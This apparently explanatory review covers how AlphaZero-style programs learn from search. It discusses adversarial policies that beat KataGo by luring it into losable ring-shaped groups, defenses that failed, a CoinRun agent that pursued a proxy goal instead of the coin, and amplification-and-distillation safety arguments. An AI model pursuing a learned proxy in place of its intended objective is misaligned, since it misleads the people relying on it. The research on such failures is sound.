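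For the two larger games, they searched for positions with large errors. They had a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times, forced it to make the moves its search ranked lowest, and collected every endgame position where the squared error exceeded 1. They found 10,241 such positions on the 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average squared errors of 2.63 and 2.36. The averages are high partly because the collection excluded smaller errors. The counts are more informative because they show that a player who departs from AlphaZero's usual lines of play can find many errors, even in endgames.

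Their measure of disagreement between policy and value can be above zero even when the two agree on the best move. It turns the values of the possible next positions into move probabilities and computes the KL divergence between the policy and these probabilities. Because values lie between −1 and 1, the probabilities are fairly flat. With one winning move and four losing ones, a perfect value network would give the winning move a probability of only 0.65, and a policy that always played that move would score 0.43. AlphaZero scored 1.41 on the collected 4×4 positions and 0.975 on the Connect Four ones, so some of the measured disagreement may not be contradiction. Still, a modified training method that sometimes chose moves by value during self-play reduced the scores to 0.327 and 0.425.

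*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports from replayed games that, as in Go, the policy plays worse without search. It suggests that search makes a large game tree manageable but also keeps the network from learning a general mapping from positions to moves.

### A strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

In Go, a mid-game search can reach the end of the game along only a tiny fraction of lines, so the evaluator's errors should matter much more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such an error in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

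Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only play legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict replies when planning its moves. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations (*visits*) per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and falls sharply just before the capture, often one move before. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

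The fault appears to be in the network. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on a ring-shaped group with its activity after they changed one stone to break the ring. A few channels in the 26th layer reacted very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The adversary won 100% of its games against the network without search, 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 and takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, yet KataGo still lost most of its games. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two largest budgets, so the difference between 41 and 36 adversary wins could be chance, but the decline from 97.3% to 72% is too large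 for that.

Search defeated an earlier attack by the same team more easily. That attack got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and it won 99.9% of games against the network without search. Under the computer rules two passes end the game, so the search has to look only one reply further to reach the real score. At 8 visits the attack still won 88% of games if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% otherwise. Search seems to correct errors with little computation when the true result is this close. The mistake about the ring is harder to correct because it happens many moves before the capture, and the game usually continues for dozens of moves afterwards.

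### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's error may be more than a small gap in its training, because training on examples of the attack did not fully fix it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

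Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly and trained an adversary against each defended program. The first defense was training on many more such positions, which later versions of KataGo had done. The second was nine rounds in which the adversary and the defender took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups by local features and fail on large groups.

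| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on attack positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
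| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The successful attacks in the table all use some kind of ring, and the rings differ in size, location and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that a human finds these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not generalize smoothly from one to the next. Since the transformer also lost to the attack, they think the cause is more likely to be self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

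More search weakened some attacks. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which got KataGo to give away two stones, won 91% at 512 visits and also won less often as the number of visits increased. So whether more search protects KataGo depends on the error being exploited.

These results support Turner on one point. At every budget tested, the search maximizes a largely learned estimate, which can strongly favor the program in a game it goes on to lose. The results give less support to his suggestion that the system pursues some correlate of winning. When KataGo loses the ring, it doesn't seem to gain anything else, such as more captured stones. It looks more like a program that is trying to win and has misjudged the position.

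### A value estimate attached to the wrong thing

An experiment with a video game shows that a learned evaluator can learn a correlate of the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that, like the red-door agent, stay competent in a new environment but pursue a proxy. KataGo's blunder is closer to incompetence than to competent pursuit of a proxy.

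In the game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent with a policy-gradient method that learns both a policy, called the *actor*, and a value estimate, called the *critic*, which guides the actor's training. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

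They then examined the two parts separately. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the wall at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had thus learned to assign high value to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor, like the critic, had learned to value the wall. An agent that followed the critic would stop at the wall or return to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The reward was for the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right. They describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

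This is a clear example of what Turner says can happen, but it does not transfer directly to AlphaZero, because the CoinRun agent has no search. With a search that used this critic and went only a few steps ahead, the agent would presumably have stopped at the wall, but a search that used the true rules and went far enough to reach the coin would have found the 10 points there, whatever the critic's estimate.

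The training data also differed. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the wall, so the critic could not learn from the reward to distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalized much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A chess evaluator trains on many games that separate the obvious proxies from winning, such as games lost by the side with more pieces. A proxy for winning could survive in AlphaZero only where self-play seldom separates it from winning. Ring-shaped groups in Go may be such a case, where a rule for judging whether stones are safe worked in nearly every training game.

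### What each claim predicts

The two claims differ on what a larger search budget should do. If AlphaZero pursues its reward, more search should correct any error in the evaluator, given the true rules and enough time. If it pursues its learned estimate, more search should improve play only where the search reaches finished games or positions that the network rates more accurately. KataGo's results lie between these predictions. Its losses fall as the budget grows, as Branwen's account predicts, but so slowly that the evaluator's error still decides most games at ten million visits. For MuZero, Branwen's account implies that search will converge only on what the learned model predicts, and unrestricted search with that model often fails.

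Branwen and Turner also differ about unfamiliar positions. If Branwen is right, the program should need more search time in these positions, and the distance to the end of the game should matter most. If Turner is right, the program should make confident mistakes in positions unlike its training games, and these need not resemble a good player's mistakes. Tic-tac-toe fits Branwen's account because the end of the game is near and AlphaZero plays perfectly, even though the network's estimates are poor in rarely visited positions. The ring attack fits Turner's account because the positions are strange and their consequences lie many moves ahead.

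A rule change, like the new scoring in the two-move game, would distinguish the claims more directly. Suppose stalemate became a win for the player who forced it, and a trained AlphaZero played under this rule without retraining. In an endgame with stalemate a few moves away, the search would reach the stalemate and score it as a win, so AlphaZero would start playing for it. In the opening, where every estimate comes from the old network, AlphaZero would keep playing for wins under the old rules. By this test, AlphaZero pursues its reward when its search can reach the end of the game, and its learned value estimate otherwise.

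## How expert iteration trains a policy on the results of search

AlphaZero uses the visit counts from each search twice, first to choose a move and then as a training target for its policy. A policy trained to imitate the search might learn the search's objective or only its moves. Which of these happens is easier to examine in expert iteration, because its first version trained only a policy.

### The loop

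Anthony and colleagues begin with an apprentice policy, which may know nothing about the game, and build an expert by letting a tree search consult it. Each round then has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself without searching, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. The expert searches from each collected position and produces a target for the apprentice to imitate.
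3. A new apprentice network learns to predict the target from the position alone.
4. The program rebuilds the expert around the new apprentice, so that the next searches start from better guesses about which moves deserve attention.

The search finds strong play for one position at a time, and its results do not carry over to other positions, so the network has to generalize from them. Ordinary imitation learning stops after step 3, which normally leaves the apprentice no better than the expert, whereas expert iteration also improves the expert. The gain from each round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the old apprentice and how much of that gap the new apprentice closes.

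The experiments used Hex on a 9×9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The first expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. Whenever a simulation reached a new position, the program played random moves to the end of the game and backed up the result through the tree. So the first apprentice learned from a search whose values all came from the rules of Hex, although they were averages that depended heavily on random play.

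### Imitating a choice or a distribution

The expert can hand over its result in two forms. A *chosen-move target* consists only of a*, the move with the most visits, and the apprentice's loss is

−log p(a*)

where p is the apprentice's policy. A *visit-distribution target* keeps the share of simulations that each move received. If n(a) is the number of simulations through move a and n is the total, the loss is

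−Σ (n(a)/n) log p(a)

Suppose the search gave move A 5,100 of its 10,000 simulations and move B 4,900, while the apprentice gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. The chosen-move loss is 2.30, and the visit-distribution loss is 1.23. If the search had given A 9,900 simulations, the chosen-move loss would still be 2.30, but the visit-distribution loss would rise to 2.28. The visit-distribution loss therefore penalizes the apprentice less for favoring the wrong one of two similar moves than for making a clear mistake.

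Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its visit distributions, using the same 100,000 positions. The two networks had similar error rates when predicting the search's chosen move, 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. Yet the network trained on visit distributions was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, presumably because its errors were less serious. Visit distributions also help in the full loop, because later searches use the apprentice's probabilities for every move, including those the expert rejected.

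They then collected three more batches of 100,000 positions from games that the latest apprentice had played, which added 120 Elo points. The final network, choosing moves without any search, won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned to imitate. That is too close to half to show that either was stronger, but it means that a single pass through a network had replaced 10,000 simulations without a measurable loss of strength. The two may still choose different moves, since the first network had missed the search's choice in nearly half of positions.

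Feeding the network back into the search had a much larger effect. The program added a bonus of 100 · p(a)/(n(a) + 1) to each move's usual score, which steers early simulations toward moves to which the apprentice gives high probability. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Running the network made the search about half as fast, but speed matters much less, since doubling the simulations of the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

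Over further rounds, expert iteration learned stronger policies, and learned them faster, than a policy-gradient method that started from the same network. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Anthony and colleagues eventually added a value network, trained on the results of the apprentice's own games, so the expert's scores combined real results with a learned estimate. With 10,000 simulations per move, the finished program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, running the same number. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

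### AlphaZero's training loss

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for AlphaGo Zero. For each position in its training games, AlphaZero adjusts its network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

that Silver and colleagues give. Here z is the game's result for the player to move, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's distribution over moves and p is the policy. The last part discourages large weights, and its constant c has nothing to do with the exploration constant in the search.

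With a temperature of 1, π(a) is the move's share of the visits, N(a)/N_total, and the middle term of the loss is identical to the visit-distribution loss in Hex. AlphaZero adds the value term. The two programs also get their training positions differently. AlphaZero's search plays both sides of every training game, whereas in Hex the apprentice played without search. Games between experts would have required too much computation for the Hex team, since AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much in training as the Hex program did.

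The program can store the policy's target, π, as soon as the search ends, but it can't fill in the value estimate's target, z, until the game ends (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026).

In the earlier example, the network's priors for moves A, B and C were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and five simulations produced visit shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and White went on to lose, the value term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v. The policy term is −0.4 log 0.6 − 0.6 log 0.3 = 0.93, and training shifts the policy from A toward B, as it would if White had won.

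The game's result, z, appears only in the value term of the loss, so no part of the loss rewards the policy for winning. The result affects the policy indirectly. Results train the value estimate, which guides later searches, and those searches supply the policy's targets. A search that reaches the end of a game also uses the real score directly. The policy and value outputs share most of the network, so training on z also changes the layers that the policy uses.

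A network computes its move probabilities by giving each move an unbounded score and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The derivative of the policy term with respect to move a's score is p(a) − π(a), so it depends only on the probabilities that the network and the search give that move. In the example, the derivative is 0.2 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so training lowers the scores of A and C and raises B's. When π equals p, all of these derivatives are zero and the policy term produces no update from that position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as a practical danger for anyone with limited computing power. Short searches that mostly repeat the network's first preference yield many positions but little new information, while very deep searches yield good targets but too few of them.

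### Two evaluators with one visit distribution

A search of 800 simulations may evaluate hundreds of positions, but the training target contains only one number for each legal move. These numbers show that the search ranked one move above another, but not whether the higher-ranked move wins a piece, prevents a checkmate or leads to positions that the value network overrates.

Two searches with different objectives can therefore produce the same training data. Suppose that in a simplified chess game, White can capture a piece or retreat, and a search evaluates only the position after each move. One version of the search uses an evaluator that estimates the result of the game, and another uses one that only counts pieces. In all the training positions, capturing leaves White a piece ahead and in a better position to win, so both evaluators give 0.5 to the capture and 0 to the retreat. In a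 new position, White can also capture a piece, but will probably be checkmated a few moves later if it does.

The visit shares below come from the formula y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), with equal priors and λ = 0.1.

| Position | Evaluator | Value of capture | Value of retreat | Visits to capture | Visits to retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Estimates the result | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
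| Training | Counts pieces | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| New | Estimates the result | −0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| New | Counts pieces | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If we train one policy on each search, with the same starting weights and the same positions in the same order, every target and update is the same, so the two networks end up with identical weights. They would also be identical under the full AlphaZero loss. The two searches choose moves with the same probabilities, so with the same random numbers they play the same games and get the same results.

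In the new position, this network may capture, as the piece counter would, or it may retreat. Its choice depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the rest of its training data. It can't depend on which evaluator the search used, because the network would have been the same with the other evaluator.

The evaluators don't even need to give the same numbers. In the formula above, from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, only the differences between values matter. If the piece counter added 0.3 to every value, α would rise by 0.3 and the visit shares would stay the same. (AlphaZero's actual search gives unvisited moves a starting value of 0, so the constant could alter its first few simulations.)

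In practice, a search evaluates many positions for each target, so two evaluators would produce the same targets only if they agreed on nearly all of those positions or differed in ways that cancel out. A single training position with a piece offered as bait would also make their targets differ, and self-play in chess produces many such positions. The ambiguity is more likely to remain in situations that self-play rarely produces, such as the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged.

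The example also doesn't rule out an evaluator inside the policy, since a network could learn to predict visit distributions by computing something like a value for each move. But training would have selected that evaluator because it gave the right distributions, and the target would not favor the search's own evaluator over any other that gave the same distributions.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) distinguish search outputs by the information they preserve. The selected move preserves only the decision, while the visit distribution adds the relative support for the alternatives. The lines of play that the search followed also show the consequences used to compare the moves. The researchers ran searches in four board games, wrote out the preferred line and an alternative as text, and used the text to train language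 models.

After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its games in 15 unfamiliar board games, up from 15%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. A control model trained in the same way, but with a simple rule-based player that did no search as its teacher, reached 35% and 33.9, so search accounts for a minority of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two teachers led to the same results in the games. The written lines also show only part of the search's objective. They include a result only if they reach the end of the game. Lines that stop earlier describe the moves but not why the value network rated the resulting position highly.

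### Search in training and search in play

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a self-play program uses search both to generate training examples and, after training, to choose moves in real games. If most of the benefit of search comes during training, a policy could keep most of its ability after someone removes the search and the objective it used.

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured the two contributions in MuZero, which searches a learned model. The eight tasks were three video games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches a randomly initialized policy and 100% matches the complete MuZero. The simplest version looked only one step ahead to make its training targets and chose actions directly from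 its policy. The other versions added full search in one or more places.

| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Making policy targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Making policy targets and choosing actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search helps training by supplying better targets and by leading the program into better situations to learn from, and these benefits add up. When training uses search in both ways, searching after training adds less than ten points in the median task. Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough to produce a reasonably strong policy, even in Sokoban and Go.

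These are medians, and there were two exceptions where search after training was crucial: Go and Acrobot, a control problem in which the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. The Go result is consistent with AlphaGo Zero, which was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search. How much of a search's ability a policy can learn seems to depend on the task, and board games that require precise calculation are among the hardest cases.

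Hamrick and colleagues also found that the policy and the value estimate had learned different things. Performance collapsed when they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn, ignores the prior and takes the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, the program did far better by following its policy without search. Performance also collapsed when the breadth-first search used the true simulator, which left the value estimate as the only learned part it relied on. This is probably because the value estimate is inaccurate for actions that the policy rarely takes, and an ordinary tree search seldom visits those.

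This is evidence that the policy is not a compressed copy of the value estimate, because following such a copy should give results similar to maximizing the value. The policy instead avoided actions that the value estimate overrated.

The expert does not have to be a tree search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaces the tree with brief reinforcement learning during play. At the start of each game, the program makes a temporary copy of its policy network. Before each move, it uses the copy to simulate continuations, estimates the value of the positions they reach with the value network, and adjusts the copy's last layers to make the higher-valued continuations more likely. The program still chooses the first move of each simulation with AlphaZero's selection formula, and it counts how often it tries each first move.

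In Hex, this method was about 20 Elo points weaker than tree search with the same number of simulations, and about 65 points stronger than simulations with a fixed policy. Such differences compound over expert iteration, and training with tree search produced clearly stronger networks. The version without a tree still learned the game from scratch and beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273.

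The comparison shows that expert iteration only requires an expert that makes better decisions than the apprentice can make alone. The program also blurs the boundary between search and training, because it changes network weights while deciding on a move. The objective is the value network's output, which multiplies every update to the temporary copy of the policy. The permanent policy is trained only on the resulting visit counts.

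### Amplification and distillation

The loop has uses outside games if the expert can be any procedure that improves on the apprentice. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes AlphaGo Zero as an example of a general scheme. In *amplification*, the system consults its current policy many times to reach a better decision than the policy would reach in one step. AlphaGo Zero does this with tree search. Distillation then trains the policy on these decisions, and the next round amplifies the improved policy, so the training target improves as the policy does.

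Christiano was interested in safety. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it is unclear where to get one that reliably tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero can also be seen as a program that repeatedly applies an improvement procedure to its policy and approaches a *fixed point*, a policy that the procedure no longer changes. If each round made a policy more capable while preserving its aims, a weak policy with good aims could become a powerful one with the same aims.

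A search like AlphaZero's changes the prior only where moves differ in value, so a policy is a fixed point only if all the moves it might play have the same value. Otherwise, each round shifts probability toward moves with higher values in the search. An earlier example used priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and λ = 0.1. If the network imitates the search perfectly and the values stay the same, the policy in that example changes as follows.

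| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The penalty for moving away from the prior doesn't preserve the original preference for A, because each round's result becomes the next round's prior. Over several rounds, the policy's initial preferences fade and the values determine its final ones. This kind of amplification still requires a good reward function, but uses it inside the search.

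Christiano accepts that tree search for a simple goal in the real world would not preserve a policy's aims. The reason, according to one commenter on his essay, is that optimizing an imperfect objective strongly enough will go wrong. Christiano hopes that a different kind of amplification would do better, such as having a question-answering system break a question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. He suggests that if the system's aims are close enough to good at the start, thinking for longer might improve both its judgment and its aims. He proposes this as a research direction and gives no experimental evidence for it.

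The commenters raise a separate problem with distillation. One calls making distillation safe the hardest part of the approach, because ordinary supervised learning doesn't guarantee safety. As the two evaluators illustrate, even if amplification preserves the policy's aims perfectly and the new policy copies every amplified decision in training, the new policy may still act on a different aim in a position that training didn't cover. A reply points to possible remedies, including searching for inputs on which the new policy fails and inspecting how it works inside.

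Another commenter notes that AlphaGo Zero has an advantage over the general scheme because every simulated game of Go played to the end has a winner, even when both players move at random. These results keep correcting the policy. In AlphaZero's loss, z supplies the same information. If B in the table were really a losing move, a policy that played it more often would lose more games, the value estimate would fall, and later searches would select B less often. A system that answers open-ended questions has no final score to correct it, so a mistake that enters the policy in one round can become part of the teacher in the next.

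## What a chess network trained on search results computes

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Its policy network is trained to match visit distributions and can then choose moves without a search program. Researchers can therefore use it to study what distillation leaves in a network's weights. This might be rules about which moves suit which positions, or a way of working out what will happen next.

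### How the network works

Three studies examine the same Leela network, a 15-layer transformer with about 100 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the board's 64 squares, as transformer language models do for each piece of text. In every layer, 24 *attention heads* move information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. After the last layer, a policy head turns the activations into move probabilities, and a value head turns them into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

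Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this network learned by supervised training on searches that an earlier Leela model had run. Unlike AlphaZero's network, it therefore imitated searches that it did not guide. Besides the visit distributions from those searches, it also learned from the results of games through its value head, which shares all 15 layers with the policy head.

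A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players. Jenner and colleagues also note that such networks play better if a program tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the position the value head rates highest. The value head can therefore supply information that the policy's choice does not reflect.

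### Three tests for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses information about future moves to choose its current move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these.

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. The network receives only the position before the knight moves, so it must compute any information about the rook on h4 itself.

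The first test was *activation patching*. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move but hardly affects the small network's output. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the correct move's probability falls sharply, the output depended on information stored at that square and layer.

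They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55. In the last layers, the first move's landing square became the most important.

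In the second test, Jenner and colleagues looked for how information travels between these two squares. Attention head 12 in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). They set only this one of the head's 4,096 connections to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

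They also found heads whose connections follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, a rook on h4 gives checkmate because of the squares it attacks from there. Cutting the connections from the third move's landing square, in the heads for the piece that would stand there, should remove information about the squares that piece would attack. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5.

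The third test used a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself. This shows that the information is present in Leela's activations, while the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the first two tests.

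The effects are stronger in the 83% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the single connection in layer 12 matters less than the head's other connections combined. This head may therefore be specialized for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they do not have a full description of how it looks ahead when it does.

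The policy's training target did not include later moves, but the network learned to represent them, presumably because this helped it predict the visit distribution or the game's result. Training a network on a search's outputs can therefore lead it to carry out part of the search itself, even though nobody designed it to.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tests to longer lines. The landing square of the fifth move affected the output in most types of puzzle, while that of the seventh had a small effect. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

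The effect of a future move depended on which moves landed on the same square. It was strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, and weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The same ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network reuses general mechanisms at different depths.

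But the mechanisms look specialized. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in layer 12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it does not. The network could have learned a set of patterns that each cover a few moves, instead of one procedure for planning. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle which it is.

Cruz then looked for alternative lines, using strict filters to narrow about four million puzzles to 609. In these, the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move was followed by a fairly predictable reply and third move. Patching the landing square of one line's third move, which disturbs the network's information about how that line continues, often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

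This shows that the network can represent two lines at once and that information about each affects its choice. It does not show much about how the network compares them. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so if two moves share most of the probability, anything that lowers one move's probability raises the other's. The head in layer 12 also seemed to process the two lines independently. But it did connect squares from different lines in a few positions that Cruz constructed by hand, with two ways to force checkmate.

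### The difference between look-ahead and search

Look-ahead requires only that information about future moves contributes to the choice of the current move. Search, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term to define an optimizer, also requires several options and a criterion for ranking them, both of which AlphaZero's search program has.

Jenner and colleagues studied a single line in each puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz's experiments add a second line but do not identify a criterion for choosing between the two. To find one, researchers would have to locate a quantity inside the network that tracks how good the position at the end of each line is, and show that changing it for one line changes the network's move in the expected direction.

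The network gives every legal move a score, which it converts into a probability. But any network that chooses between categories does this, including the image classifiers that Hubinger and colleagues say are generally not optimizers. The chess network could score a move by evaluating its consequences or by recognizing a pattern, such as a knight that can be sacrificed near the king. The look-ahead results make it more plausible that the network evaluates consequences in some positions, but they don't show what the evaluation would measure.

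### Reading a move from every layer

Cruz noticed that the head in layer 12 could attend mainly to the squares of the best line even when the network chose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied many such cases by finding which move each layer would play.

Their method extends the *logit lens*, a technique that applies a network's output stage to its intermediate activations. To read layer 8, for example, they run the network normally up to that layer and set to zero everything the attention and feed-forward parts of later layers would add. They keep the later rescaling steps, which this type of transformer needs, and pass the result to the unchanged policy head. The layers run from 0 to 14, and the last gives the network's actual output.

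In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing a knight on g3. The network's top-ranked move changes several times through its layers before the output.

| Layer | Preferred move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Queen captures on b2 | 28% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 (correct) | 27% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, a check that loses the queen | 49% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 (correct) | 49% |
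| 14 (output) | Knight to g3 (correct) | 88% |

Later layers generally play better. In a tournament between the layers, layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1,082, layer 13 had 1,670 and the full network had 2,268. Training never required an intermediate layer to produce good moves, so these ratings may partly reflect a mismatch between the intermediate layers and the policy head. But the last layer clearly contributes a lot to the network's play.

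The network also loses some correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move is the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the output. In one close case, the correct move was a queen sacrifice, which had a probability of 57% in layer 13. The last layer cut it to 36.0%, just below a pawn move at 36.1%.

They collected forgotten puzzles using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required that, after the correct first move, the network give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves under similar filters.

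The forgotten moves are mostly aggressive. The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move gives check in 76.9%. In 68.3%, the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor checks. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

An intermediate layer could produce the correct move by luck, because there are many layers, puzzle solutions are often checks and captures, and some layers favor those moves anyway. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

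The results resembled those for solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. By one measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for patching.

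They also tested how often finding the solution in layer 13 depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was the top choice in layer 13, and cut the connection in layer 12. The correct move was no longer the top choice in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the share to 44.4%.

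Sandmann and colleagues call these shares lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. Even so, the evidence that the network found the solution by looking ahead is stronger for some forgotten puzzles than for others. In more than half of the 2,068 puzzles, the correct move still ranked first without either connection, so a simpler rule could have been enough to select it.

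The last layer's feed-forward part seems to cause most of the forgetting. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice just before this part runs.

### Steering the network away from safe play

Because the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine that evaluated positions with hand-written terms such as king safety and threats. For a term c and a layer with move probabilities p, they calculated

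Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

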